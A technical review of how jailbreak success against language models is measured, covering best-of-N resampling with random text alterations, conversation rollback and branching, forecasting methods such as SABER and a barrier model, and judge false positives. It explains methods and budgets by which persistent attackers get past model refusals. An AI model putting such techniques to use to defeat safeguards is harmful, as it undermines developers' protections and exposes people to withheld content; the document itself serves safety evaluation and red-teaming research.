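# What single-run red-teaming of language models misses: repeated and branching attacks

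## What a red-team result measures, and what a persistent attacker can do

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It began in military war-gaming, where a "red team" played the enemy against its own side's plans, and then spread to cybersecurity (Alvarado Garcia, Wan et al., *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 2026). People who red-team language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly look for messages that get a model to produce something its developer wants it to withhold. Finding and sending such messages is called jailbreaking, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al.) defines by its purpose of getting past safeguards to harmful content.

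A red-team test needs an attacker, a target, a list of requests and a judge. The attacker may be a person, a script or another language model, and the target is the model or deployed system under test. Each request is one harmful goal that the attacker tries to get the target to fulfill. AdvBench, a widely used list, contains 520 requests. The judge, a person or a program, decides whether an output counts as a success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a chain in which the attacker turns a request into a message, the target responds, and the judge returns 1 or 0. An attempt is one complete pass from the first message to the verdict.

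Red-team results are usually summarized as an attack success rate (ASR). Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported one. They describe it as the proportion of attempts that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that this description is misleading because researchers normally compute the share of goals met. The two figures are the same when the attacker makes one attempt per goal, but they can differ greatly when the attacker makes fifty and the tester counts the goal as met if any of them works.

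Even with one attempt per request, the measured success rate depends on the judge as well as the target model. Wan and colleagues ran eight judges over identical responses from two models and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. A success also shows only that the model produced harmful content. The central criticism in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) is that red-team exercises end once such content appears, so they leave open whether anybody could do damage with it.

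### Why the same message can fail and then succeed

A language model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the software draws one of them at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that, after some message, the token that opens a refusal has probability 95% and the token that opens an answer has 5%. About one response in twenty then starts out as an answer, although nothing in the message has changed. (Real refusals do not hang on one token, but the same lottery runs at every step.)

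A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. The software divides the model's scores by the temperature, T, before turning them into probabilities, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. In the example, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of refusal at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they rise to 361 to 1, and about 0.3% of responses begin with the answer. At T = 2 they fall to about 4.4 to 1, and nearly 19% do. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the variation should disappear.

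In practice, some variation remains even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from an AI company, traces it mainly to server load. A server processes many users' messages together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum and occasionally a different token. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has also warned in its developer reference that results at temperature 0 are not fully deterministic. Testers can't always lower the temperature, either. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the setting has no effect on that model.

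In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often refusals vary when the same harmful request is repeated. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, with no attack technique, to four models of modest size. Each request was sent 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (a seed fixes the sequence of random draws). A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. The range was 5% to 12% at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of this variation came from the judge changing its verdict rather than the target changing its response.

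These figures count a switch from refusal to a hedged partial answer as a flip, and they come from four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are poor stand-ins for today's strongest systems. Results also varied widely across requests. Most requests got the same label all 20 times, but 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material were unstable, which Larsen defines as having fewer than 16 of 20 responses share a label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. An attacker's odds of success from repeating a request therefore differ greatly from one request to the next.

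### Four kinds of attacker

Imagine a crossword website with a chat assistant. The operator has told the assistant to give hints but never reveal an answer, and a visitor wants the answer to one clue. The tree below shows several ways the conversation might go, with each line giving the visitor's move and its result.

```
Empty conversation
├─ Demand for the answer ............. refused
└─ Question about how clues work ..... explained
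   └─ Plea for a hint ................ hint given   [state H]
      ├─ Demand for the answer ....... refused
      ├─ Same demand, new draw ....... refused
      └─ Guess, to be checked ........ answer revealed
```

Each point in the tree is a dialogue state, which is the full conversation up to that turn. The next response depends on all of it. State H, for instance, contains the question about clues, the explanation, the plea and the hint.

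The simplest attacker is a visitor who makes one attempt. They ask how clues work, get a hint, demand the answer, are refused and leave. A tester would record a failed attack. A single-run test includes only visitors who make one attempt.

An attacker who resamples sends the same message, or a slightly altered one, from the same dialogue state to get a new response, as in the repeated demand under H. If the attacker instead typed the demand again below the refusal, the refusal would be part of the history and could influence later responses.

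A third visitor restarts by abandoning the conversation and opening a new one, with either the same approach or a different one. Restarting differs from resampling only when the attack takes more than one message.

Rollback means returning to an earlier dialogue state and continuing differently from there. The visitor returns to H, where the history includes the hint but not the refusal, and offers a guess. Exploring several continuations from one state this way is called a branching attack. Trying all three endings under H takes five messages with rollback, compared with nine if the visitor restarts each time.

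An attacker can return to an earlier point in a conversation using ordinary features of these services. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that a program that uses Claude through the developer interface normally sends the whole conversation with every new message, because the service keeps no record between calls. To return to an earlier point, the program sends a shorter history. In September 2025, OpenAI gave ordinary ChatGPT users a button that does much the same thing, letting them branch a conversation at any point and keep the original, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just quietly rolled out a game-changing upgrade*. OpenAI meant it for exploring tangents. A service may still notice or limit a user who does this hundreds of times.

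### ASR@1 and ASR@N

ASR@1 is the share of requests that succeed when the attacker makes one attempt at each. ASR@N is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If a request succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

ASR@N is the average of this quantity over all the requests in the test.

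Suppose two models both have an ASR@1 of 1%. In the uniform model, each attempt at any request succeeds with probability 0.01. In the split model, 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do.

| Attempts per request | Uniform model | Split model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | above 99.9% | 1% |

With a hundred attempts at each request, an attacker gets the uniform model to comply with nearly two thirds of the requests on the list, but gets nothing from the split model beyond what the first attempt got. A single-run test of 100 requests cannot distinguish the two models, because the expected number of successes is one for both. Repeating the successful request would distinguish them, since the split model complies every time, while the uniform model refuses 99 times in 100.

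These two cases are the extremes. The formula rises steeply for small p and then flattens, so for a fixed average p, ASR@N is highest when every request has the same probability of success and lowest when a few requests always succeed and the rest never do. If a model's ASR@1 is 1%, we can therefore conclude only that its ASR@100 is between 1% and 63%, assuming that attempts are independent and the probabilities don't change.

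Chouldechova and colleagues observed movement along this range in two versions of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. They used 100 harmful requests and drew 49 responses per request under each of 49 settings for temperature and related controls. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts climbed as the temperature rose. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance of success to a slight one. Those small probabilities barely affect the average, but they add up quickly over 49 draws.

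Mixing up the two measures can make a mediocre attack look like a great one. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 responses per request and another scored 31% with one. With 392 tries, a request with p = 0.01 succeeds at least once with probability 98%, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. In another test, they sent undisguised requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 elaborate jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues say many of their requests were hardly harmful, so the 83% is not alarming, but an elaborate method ought to beat it.

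Repeated attempts can change which attack ranks higher. Feng and colleagues compared attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and found that a method based on simple text alterations was less successful than a more sophisticated one after one attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. They also fit a curve that forecasts ASR@N for large N from a small number of attempts.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) make the opposite complaint in *The Great Pretender*, that published success rates are too high. They describe jailbreak messages that worked once, were recorded as successes, and then worked in only five of ten repeats. They propose counting a message as successful only if all k verdicts are harmful. This standard is much stricter than ASR@N. A message with an even chance of working succeeds at least once in ten independent tries 99.9% of the time, but succeeds in all ten only 0.1% of the time.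 The stricter count suits someone who needs an attack to work on demand. ASR@N is the right measure for an attacker who needs a set of instructions only once, because nine failures in ten tries only take time.

The formula fits branching attacks less well because it assumes that attempts are independent. Continuations from the same dialogue state share their opening, so they tend to succeed or fail together. It is also unclear what should count as one attempt. A fairer comparison gives every attacker the same query budget, meaning the number of messages it may send to the target, and counts how many requests each attacker gets the target to fulfill.

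### What a test has covered

Red-teamers also report coverage, the part of some space that a test has explored. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the aim as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". But red-teamers use the word "coverage" for at least three different spaces.

Coverage of requests describes which harms the testers asked about, and coverage of attack techniques describes how they asked. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) measures coverage of requests over the categories of a content policy and, optionally, over languages. *CART* (2026), a system for automated red-teaming, separates risk categories, which specify what can go wrong, from strategies, which specify how to test for it. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which tests AI agents, counts combinations of both. Its 9 risk categories and 12 strategies make 108 pairs, and its first 500 successful attacks reached more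 than 95 of them in one of its two test settings and more than 65 in the other.

Such percentages depend heavily on how attacks are categorized. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts known attacks into a grid and checks which cells the common benchmarks test. The benchmarks cover about 80% of the grid when each cell is weighted by its number of known attacks. But 74% of those attacks belong to one heavily studied group, bypassing safety training, and no benchmark tests any attack meant to disrupt a service. The paper's preferred measure is the share of cells tested, because it exposes this gap.

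Coverage of dialogue states is how much of the conversation tree a test has visited. High coverage of requests and techniques is almost no evidence of it, because a tester can try every request with every technique and still follow only one path each time. The tree is also far too big to test in full. With only ten possible messages per turn, five turns give 100,000 paths, not counting the different responses the model might give to each message. Any coverage percentage therefore needs a rule for treating similar states as one.

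So a target can have an ASR@1 of 1% on a test that covers every request on the list, and a patient attacker might still succeed on only 1% of those requests or on most of them. Only repeated and branching tests can show which is true of actual models, and how much of any gap comes from plain repetition and how much from returning to a promising point in the conversation.

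## Best-of-N sampling and SABER: predicting thousands of attempts from a hundred

The simplest persistent attack is to alter a message at random and resend it until a version succeeds. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) automated this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their program took a request, shuffled letters inside words, changed capitalization, swapped in stray characters and sent the result to the target model. A judge model graded the response, and people checked whatever it flagged. After a failure, the program altered the original request in a new random way and tried again, up to 10,000 times. "Best-of-N" means that the attacker makes N attempts and keeps the best one, so a single success is enough.

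The test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public list, and the targets included the main commercial models of late 2024. When asked once in plain text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fulfilled 0.6% of the requests. With random alterations, it fulfilled 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% to 50%. A run of up to 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests. These percentages are now out of date, but later forecasts build on how the success rate rose with the number of attempts.

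Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times without altering it. Altering the requests got 3.5 to 22 times as many of them fulfilled, depending on the model. But when they resent an altered message that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time.

They found that a simple formula fit most of their curves:

−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b)

The left side is 0 when every request succeeds and grows as the success rate falls, reaching 0.69 at an ASR of 50%. The constants a and b differ between targets. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the left side, so a target at 50% after 100 attempts would reach 71% after 1,000 and 84% after 10,000.

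"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested the formula as a forecast by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and extending it to 10,000. For text attacks, the forecasts missed by 4.4 percentage points on average and were consistently too low for the targets that ended with high success rates.

### Why the average follows a power law

A quantity follows a power law when multiplying N by ten always shrinks it by the same factor. That is odd here, because the chance that every attempt at a single request fails should shrink exponentially, which is far faster. If a request succeeds with probability 1% on each attempt, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

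In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) resolved the puzzle using the same jailbreaking data. They confirmed that each request on its own follows the exponential curve. The power law appears only in the average, because some requests are much harder than others.

Suppose, for example, that half the requests succeed with probability 10% per attempt, a quarter with 1%, an eighth with 0.1%, and so on, with half as many requests at each tenfold drop in probability.

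| Attempts per request | Requests still unfulfilled |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 8% |

The unfulfilled share halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, even though each request's chance of remaining unfulfilled falls exponentially. After N attempts at each request, nearly all requests with a per-attempt success probability well above 1/N have succeeded, and few of those well below 1/N have. The unfulfilled share is therefore roughly the share of requests whose success probability is below 1/N.

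Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general version. The average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. Their proof concerns −log(ASR@N), which nearly equals the unfulfilled share, 1 − ASR@N, once most requests have succeeded. So the curve at large N depends on how many requests the target almost always refuses, and ASR@1 contains very little information about those.

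The same reasoning explains why Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was an exception, with attacks succeeding faster than any power law would predict. Every request on the list succeeded within the attempts allowed, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise in the success rate. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that benchmark designers help create the power law by choosing requests that vary widely in difficulty. If so, b depends partly on which requests they choose.

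### SABER, step by step

Feng and colleagues turned this explanation into a forecasting method, SABER (scaling-aware best-of-N estimation of risk). A tester makes a modest number of attempts at each request, estimates how difficulty varies across requests, and calculates what more attempts would achieve.

The method starts by assuming that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is

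p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A small α means many requests with a success probability close to zero. The average probability, which is also ASR@1, is α/(α + β).

A request with probability p fails N times in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. To get the unfulfilled share for the whole list, one averages this over the Beta distribution. Multiplying by (1 − p)^N only raises the power of (1 − p) in the density, so the integral has the same form as before, with β + N in place of β:

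1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

This is exact if the assumption holds. For large N it simplifies to

1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−α)

The constant C equals Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The simplified formula is the power law again, with exponent α. For parameter values common in their experiments, Feng and colleagues calculate that the simplification introduces an error of less than about one percentage point once N reaches 20.

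The tester now has to estimate α and β from n attempts per request. Treating the observed success frequency as the true probability is unreliable for hard requests. If p is 0.3%, a hundred attempts will all fail 74% of the time, and the tester would then estimate p as zero, even though a thousand attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

SABER works with the counts themselves. For given values of α and β, the probability of seeing k successes in n attempts is

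Pr(k) = (n choose k) · B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

This is the Beta-binomial distribution. The software finds the α and β that make the full set of counts most probable. A count of zero is then evidence that p is low, but it doesn't set the estimate of p to zero.

The last step removes β from the forecast. The tester has already measured ASR@n, and the power law should hold at both n and N. Dividing one equation by the other cancels C:

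ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator. Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The unfulfilled share is 40%, and a tenfold increase in attempts multiplies it by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40. That leaves 16%, so the forecast for ASR@1000 is 84%. With α at 0.2 the forecast would be 75%, and with α at 0.8 it would be 94%. (One sentence in the paper has small values of α meaning fast growth, but the formulas imply the opposite.)

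Solving the same equation for N gives the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. The same target would need about 18,000 attempts to reach 95%. Feng and colleagues tested this calculation three times, using 200 attempts per request. They estimated that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

The Beta distribution assigns zero probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so the formula predicts that the attack success rate for every target approaches 100% as attempts increase. This is hard to believe in general, since some requests may never succeed, for example because a filter blocks them every time. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed fraction of requests never succeeds, which gives the curve a ceiling. That fraction is hard to estimate, because a hundred attempts cannot distinguish a request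 that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.

### How close the forecasts came

To test SABER's forecasts, Feng and colleagues ran 10,000 attempts at each of the 159 HarmBench requests. They used three attack methods: random text alterations, a model trained to write strings to add after the request (ADV-LLM), and a reasoning model trained to rewrite the request (Jailbreak-R1). The targets were GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and two different judges graded the responses, giving twelve combinations of attack, target and judge. For each combination, they drew 100 of the 10,000 attempts at random, forecast ASR@1000 from them and compared the forecast with the true figure. They repeated the draw five times.

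The paper gives its average error as 1.66 percentage points in the abstract but 1.25 in the introduction. The twelve errors in the results table average 1.66, so the abstract is right. The baseline, which uses the observed frequencies without adjustment, had an average error of 12.04 points.

Five of the twelve combinations ended with attack success rates above 98%, where any forecast that approaches 100% will be close. On the other seven, SABER's average error was 2.3 points and the baseline's was 17.2, so SABER is still more accurate, though the headline figure slightly overstates its accuracy. Its largest error was 6 points, when it forecast 82.5% and the actual rate was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low and only two were too high, which is a problem for a safety test because low forecasts understate the risk.

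Predictions from very small samples were also fairly accurate. With about 800 attempts in total, ten at each of 80 requests, the average error was 3.0 points. Errors were slightly larger with twenty attempts at each of 40 requests or five at each of 159. So a tester with a long list of requests and a small number of attempts available should make roughly ten at each request before making more at any of them.

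The fitted values also show why random alterations overtook ADV-LLM within fifteen attempts at GPT-4.1-mini. With one of the judges, the fit for ADV-LLM had α = 0.16 and β = 0.44, which implies an ASR@1 of about 27%. The fit for random alterations had α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, which implies about 15%. ADV-LLM's trained strings worked very well on some requests and almost never on others, so repetition added little. Random alterations had a modest chance of success on nearly every request, so repetition helped them more. After 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A developer who ranked the two attacks by ASR@1 would have prioritized the one that succeeds on fewer requests when repeated.

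Feng and colleagues tested the Beta assumption on all twelve combinations. Nine passed, one was marginal and two failed, mostly because too many requests had success rates near 0% or 100%. With 159 requests, a pass means only that the data did not rule out a Beta distribution. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried a variant that allowed for impossible requests. The variant did not match even the 100-attempt data it was fitted to, because the requests fell into two clusters of difficulty. Testers can run this check on data they already have. If the fitted curve misses the measured points, there is no reason to trust its predictions for larger numbers of attempts.

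The evidence for SABER ends at 1,000 attempts, the largest number for which Feng and colleagues compared a forecast with the true figure. A later study went to 10,000.

### Variations and responses are separate budgets

In a best-of-N attempt, both the alteration to the message and the target's response are random. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) counts them separately. N is the number of variations of the message and M is the number of responses the attacker draws for each variation, so the attacker sends N × M messages in all. The best-of-N experiments above have M = 1, while Larsen's stability test, which sent an unchanged request repeatedly, had N = 1.

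Suppose that half the variations of some request succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. An attacker who sends ten different variations has a 10% chance with each and gets at least one success with probability 65%. Sending one variation ten times gives only 45%, because half the time the attacker has picked a useless one. Biroli's general formula is

ASR@(N, M) = average over requests of { 1 − [average over variations of (1 − p)^M]^N }

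Here p is the success probability of one particular variation of one request. For the same total number of messages, using a new variation each time is never worse than repeating an old one. Repetition can be better if it takes less compute, as when someone runs the model on their own hardware and can process a message once before drawing several responses. For one small model, Biroli calculates that about four responses per variation is best when processing a new message takes as much compute as generating a response.

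"100 attempts" is therefore ambiguous, because it can mean 100 responses to one message or single responses to 100 variations of it. The first kind of test will usually find fewer weaknesses, and a curve fitted to one kind can't be used to predict results from the other.

Biroli then proposes a model of where p comes from, borrowed from the physics of particles that escape over an energy barrier when heat gives them a push:

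p = e^(−F − V/T), with p capped at 1

F is a barrier fixed for each request, V is an additional barrier that depends on the variation, and T is the temperature setting. F follows a bell curve across requests. For a given request, V follows an exponential distribution, so low values are the most common, and its average differs from request to request. Five numbers then describe a target under a given kind of variation: an average and a spread for each of the two barriers, and the correlation between them.

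The formula predicts that temperature affects V but not F. For a 3-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, the average F was about 1.8. A variation with that F and a 1% success rate at T = 1 should succeed about 0.06% of the time at T = 0.5 and 2.5% at T = 1.5. Biroli tested the prediction on 100 requests, using measurements at T = 1 to predict success rates at four other temperatures. The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a version in which temperature affects both V and F.

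### Does the exponent stay fixed?

With one response per variation, ASR@N depends only on the average p for each request, not on the physics behind it. SABER and the barrier model then differ only in how these probabilities are distributed. SABER uses a Beta distribution, while the barrier model's distribution is close to log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the probabilities follow a bell curve.

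A log-normal distribution can look like a Beta distribution over most of the range, but it has far fewer probabilities near zero. Fewer very hard requests therefore remain as attempts accumulate, and each tenfold increase in attempts succeeds on a larger fraction of the remaining requests than the one before. As a result, the exponent rises with N instead of staying at α.

Biroli measured this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The local exponent, which is the slope of the curve at a given N, rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. Making ten times as many attempts would leave 47% of the remaining requests unfulfilled at a slope of 0.33, and 13% at a slope of 0.89. With a stricter judge, the exponent was lower throughout but still rose from 0.13 to 0.65.

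The experiments covered five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The two Qwen models with safety training were tested on 400 AdvBench requests with 10,000 variations, while the others were tested on only 100 requests with 40 variations. Biroli made most of the variations by adding random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents each token, rather than by changing the text. This requires access to the model's internals. Results from a smaller run with altered text on the 3B model fit the same kind of curve with different parameters.

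To compare the forecasting methods, Biroli fit each one to the first 100 variations and checked its predictions against the measured results up to 10,000. The table gives the average errors as factors, so a value of 1.5 means that the predicted unfulfilled share was typically 1.5 times too large or too small. A human audit found that most responses the main judge flagged were harmless, so the rows with stricter labels deserve more weight.

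| Target and labels | Barrier model | Beta distribution, as in SABER | Power law, as in Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, main judge | 1.22 | 1.64 | about 20 |
| Qwen 3B, stricter judge | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| Qwen 3B, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| Qwen 7B, main judge | 1.23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 7B, stricter judge | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Qwen 7B, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

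The barrier model does best in every row. It also did best when Biroli fit it to half of the requests and predicted the other half. On a second list of 200 HarmBench requests, it did best under the main judge, but all the methods did about equally well under stricter labels.

These factors are not directly comparable with SABER's 1.66 points because the scales differ, but one of SABER's own results can be converted. For random alterations against GPT-4.1-mini, SABER forecast a success rate of 89.4%, and the actual rate was 92.6%, a miss of about 3 points. The predicted share of unfulfilled requests was therefore 10.6% instead of 7.4%, which is too high by a factor of 1.4. On that scale, SABER's errors in its own tests can be about as large as some of those that Biroli reports.

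The comparison was not entirely fair to SABER, though. Biroli describes the rival forecast as a Beta distribution fitted by maximum likelihood, which matches SABER's plain version. The anchored version starts from the measured ASR@100 and so corrects some of the misfit, and Feng and colleagues found it more accurate in most cases. The fits also used 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 responses per request, to forecast the results of 10,000 attempts. That is a good way to find out which curve has the right shape, but it saves no effort over running the 10,000 attempts. SABER is attractive because it needs only a hundred attempts, and it is not yet known whether the barrier model would keep its lead with so little data.

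Some older results are consistent with a rising exponent, which would explain why most of SABER's forecasts were too low and why the power-law forecasts of Hughes and colleagues were too low for the targets with the highest final attack success rates. This evidence is circumstantial, since other kinds of misfit could produce the same pattern.

For most practical purposes, it matters little whether the exponent is fixed or rises. For the target with an ASR@100 of 60%, a fixed exponent of 0.4 gives 84% after 1,000 attempts and 94% after 10,000. If the exponent instead averages 0.5 over the first tenfold increase and 0.7 over the second, the figures are 87% and 97%. Either way, a persistent attacker succeeds on nearly every request. The difference matters to someone who cares about the few requests that still fail, because the rising exponent cuts their predicted number after 10,000 attempts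 by more than half.

### When the test list runs out

There is a second dispute, about what happens at the far end of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that under strong attacks the unfulfilled share eventually falls exponentially:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

They attribute the exponential factor to a minimum success probability shared by all requests. Without an attack, or with a weak one, some requests have a success probability arbitrarily close to zero, so μ is zero and only the power law remains. A strong attack, such as adding a computer-optimized string to the request, gives even the hardest request a minimum chance of success. If that minimum is 1%, at most 0.004% of requests can be expected to remain unsuccessful after 1,000 attempts, however the probabilities above 1% are distributed. Halder and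 colleagues saw the curve bend away from a power law in this way for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, while the curve for a stronger GPT model under attack stayed close to one.

Biroli's more mundane explanation is that the list is finite. A shortened version of the earlier invented list might have fifteen requests: eight with a success probability of 10%, four with 1%, two with 0.1% and one with 0.01%. If the target doesn't change, the expected unfulfilled share is 63% after 10 attempts, 28% after 100, 11% after 1,000 and 2.5% after 10,000. After 100,000 it is 0.0003%, because only the hardest request still contributes by then, and the chance that a single request remains unfulfilled always decays exponentially.

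For the 3B Qwen model, the curve turned exponential after roughly 100 attempts under the main judge, about the number at which even the hardest of the 400 requests could be expected to have succeeded once. Under the stricter judge, this point lay beyond 10,000 attempts. When Biroli redrew the curve for random subsets of the list, it turned exponential sooner for smaller subsets. If the turn came from a floor that holds for all harmful requests, it should not keep moving as the list grows.

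A finite list can make the decline speed up well before the collapse, as it does in the fifteen-request example, but the hardest request is unlikely to be the cause of the rising exponent on the 7B model. Biroli checked this and found that no single request made up more than half of the unfulfilled share until after 5,000 attempts, while the exponent had been climbing since 30. A longer list would be a better test.

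The subset experiment is convincing for Biroli's data, but it does not refute Halder and colleagues, because it did not use optimized attack strings. Comparing curves with and without an attack would not settle the matter either, because a strong attack raises the success probability of the hardest request on the list, which makes the bend appear earlier under both explanations. Running the optimized attacks on lists of increasing length would settle it by showing whether the bend moves.

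The right curve also depends on which requests the forecast covers. A developer who cares only about these 400 requests should expect the exponential collapse. That curve is misleading for harmful requests in general, because the next 400 may include harder ones. Forecasting across many different queries requires other methods.

### Attacks that learn from earlier replies

In both SABER and the barrier model, unequal difficulty across requests shapes the curve, and ASR@1 alone cannot forecast it. Both also assume that the chance of success for any one request is the same on the thousandth attempt as on the first. The term (1 − p)^N is correct only if each attempt is independent of the earlier ones.

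In many attacks, each step depends on the results of earlier ones. In PAIR, an attacking model uses the target's reply to rewrite its next message. GCG changes a string of tokens step by step, keeping changes that make a harmful answer more likely. Biroli explicitly excludes both from the barrier model.

Even slow learning makes a large difference. Suppose an attack starts with a 0.1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise that chance by a tenth of its current value. The probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is then 70%, compared with 5% if the chance stays at 0.1%. A tester who watched only the first ten attempts would struggle to tell the two attacks apart, because both would almost certainly have failed every time.

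In one of Biroli's side experiments, random noise had a success rate of 5.6% on 30 requests to the 3B model. Shifting the noise in a direction calculated from the model's internal activity raised this to 16.4% with a small shift and 38.1% with a larger one. Shifts of the same size in random directions left it near 6%. This attacker could see inside the model, but someone who inferred a good direction from the target's replies would also do better than random search, which would make the forecast wrong.

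Two of the three attack methods in SABER's tests were trained models, but their training ended before the test began. During the test they sampled each new message without using the target's replies, so they did not learn from earlier attempts and the assumption held. p can also fall with each attempt, because a refusal that stays in the conversation may make the next refusal more likely.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran measure an attacker's effort in computing operations instead of attempts, which lets them compare random sampling, self-refinement and optimization on one scale. They fit each attack's results with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. The curve does not assume a constant chance of success, so it can summarize an attack that learns, but it also lacks SABER's basis for predicting the next nine hundred attempts from the first hundred. If an attack improves as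 it goes, its early failures are weak evidence about later attempts, and a SABER forecast based on them can be far too low.

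## Judge errors and duplicate attempts: when repeated tests mislead

Each repeat of an attack gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. ASR@N counts a request as fulfilled if the judge flags any of N outputs, so one wrong flag among a thousand correct verdicts would count as a success. This is the most serious objection to high ASR@N figures, because a target that never produced anything harmful would still appear to fail if the test ran long enough.

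Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, independently each time. The chance that it flags none of 1,000 harmless outputs is 0.999^1000, or 37%, so 63% of 1,000-attempt series would contain at least one false success. That share is 1% for 10 attempts, 9.5% for 100 and over 99.9% for 10,000. A target that never produces harmful output would therefore show the same curve of measured success against number of attempts as one that produces it in 0.1% of attempts and is judged without error.

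Judge errors inflate ASR@N less when they cluster on a few requests. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of outputs for a tenth of the requests and none for the rest, its average error rate is 0.1%, but at most 10% of requests can be falsely counted as successes. To correct an ASR@N figure, a tester has to know both how often the judge errs and on which requests.

### A correction based on 400 human labels

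*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) checks whether judge errors could explain the effect of repetition. Beyer and colleagues ran five published attacks on four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. Most of these attacks improve a message step by step, then draw a single response at the end. The researchers saved the message from every step and drew many responses to each. StrongREJECT, a judge model designed to produce few false positives, scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

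One step of improving an attack message took as much computation as drawing 35 to 392 extra responses, depending on the method. With total computation held equal, shifting some of it from improving messages to drawing responses raised attack success rates by up to 37 percentage points.

Two people then labelled 400 responses that the judge had flagged. Some came from tests with a single response, and the others came from series in which the judge had flagged only one response, so a wrong flag would create a false success. The labellers agreed with only 54% of the flags in the second group.

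Even so, the correction to ASR@50 was small, because most successful requests had several flagged responses. If each flag independently has a 54% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 79% for a request with two flags and 98% for one with five. The table gives the results for GCG, the attack that adjusts a string of tokens step by step.

| Target | ASR@1, judge only | ASR@1, corrected | ASR@50, judge only | ASR@50, corrected |
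|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 20% | 73% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 25% | 65% | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B, extra safety training | 6% | 5% | 37% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B, added defence | 3% | 2% | 12% | 11% |

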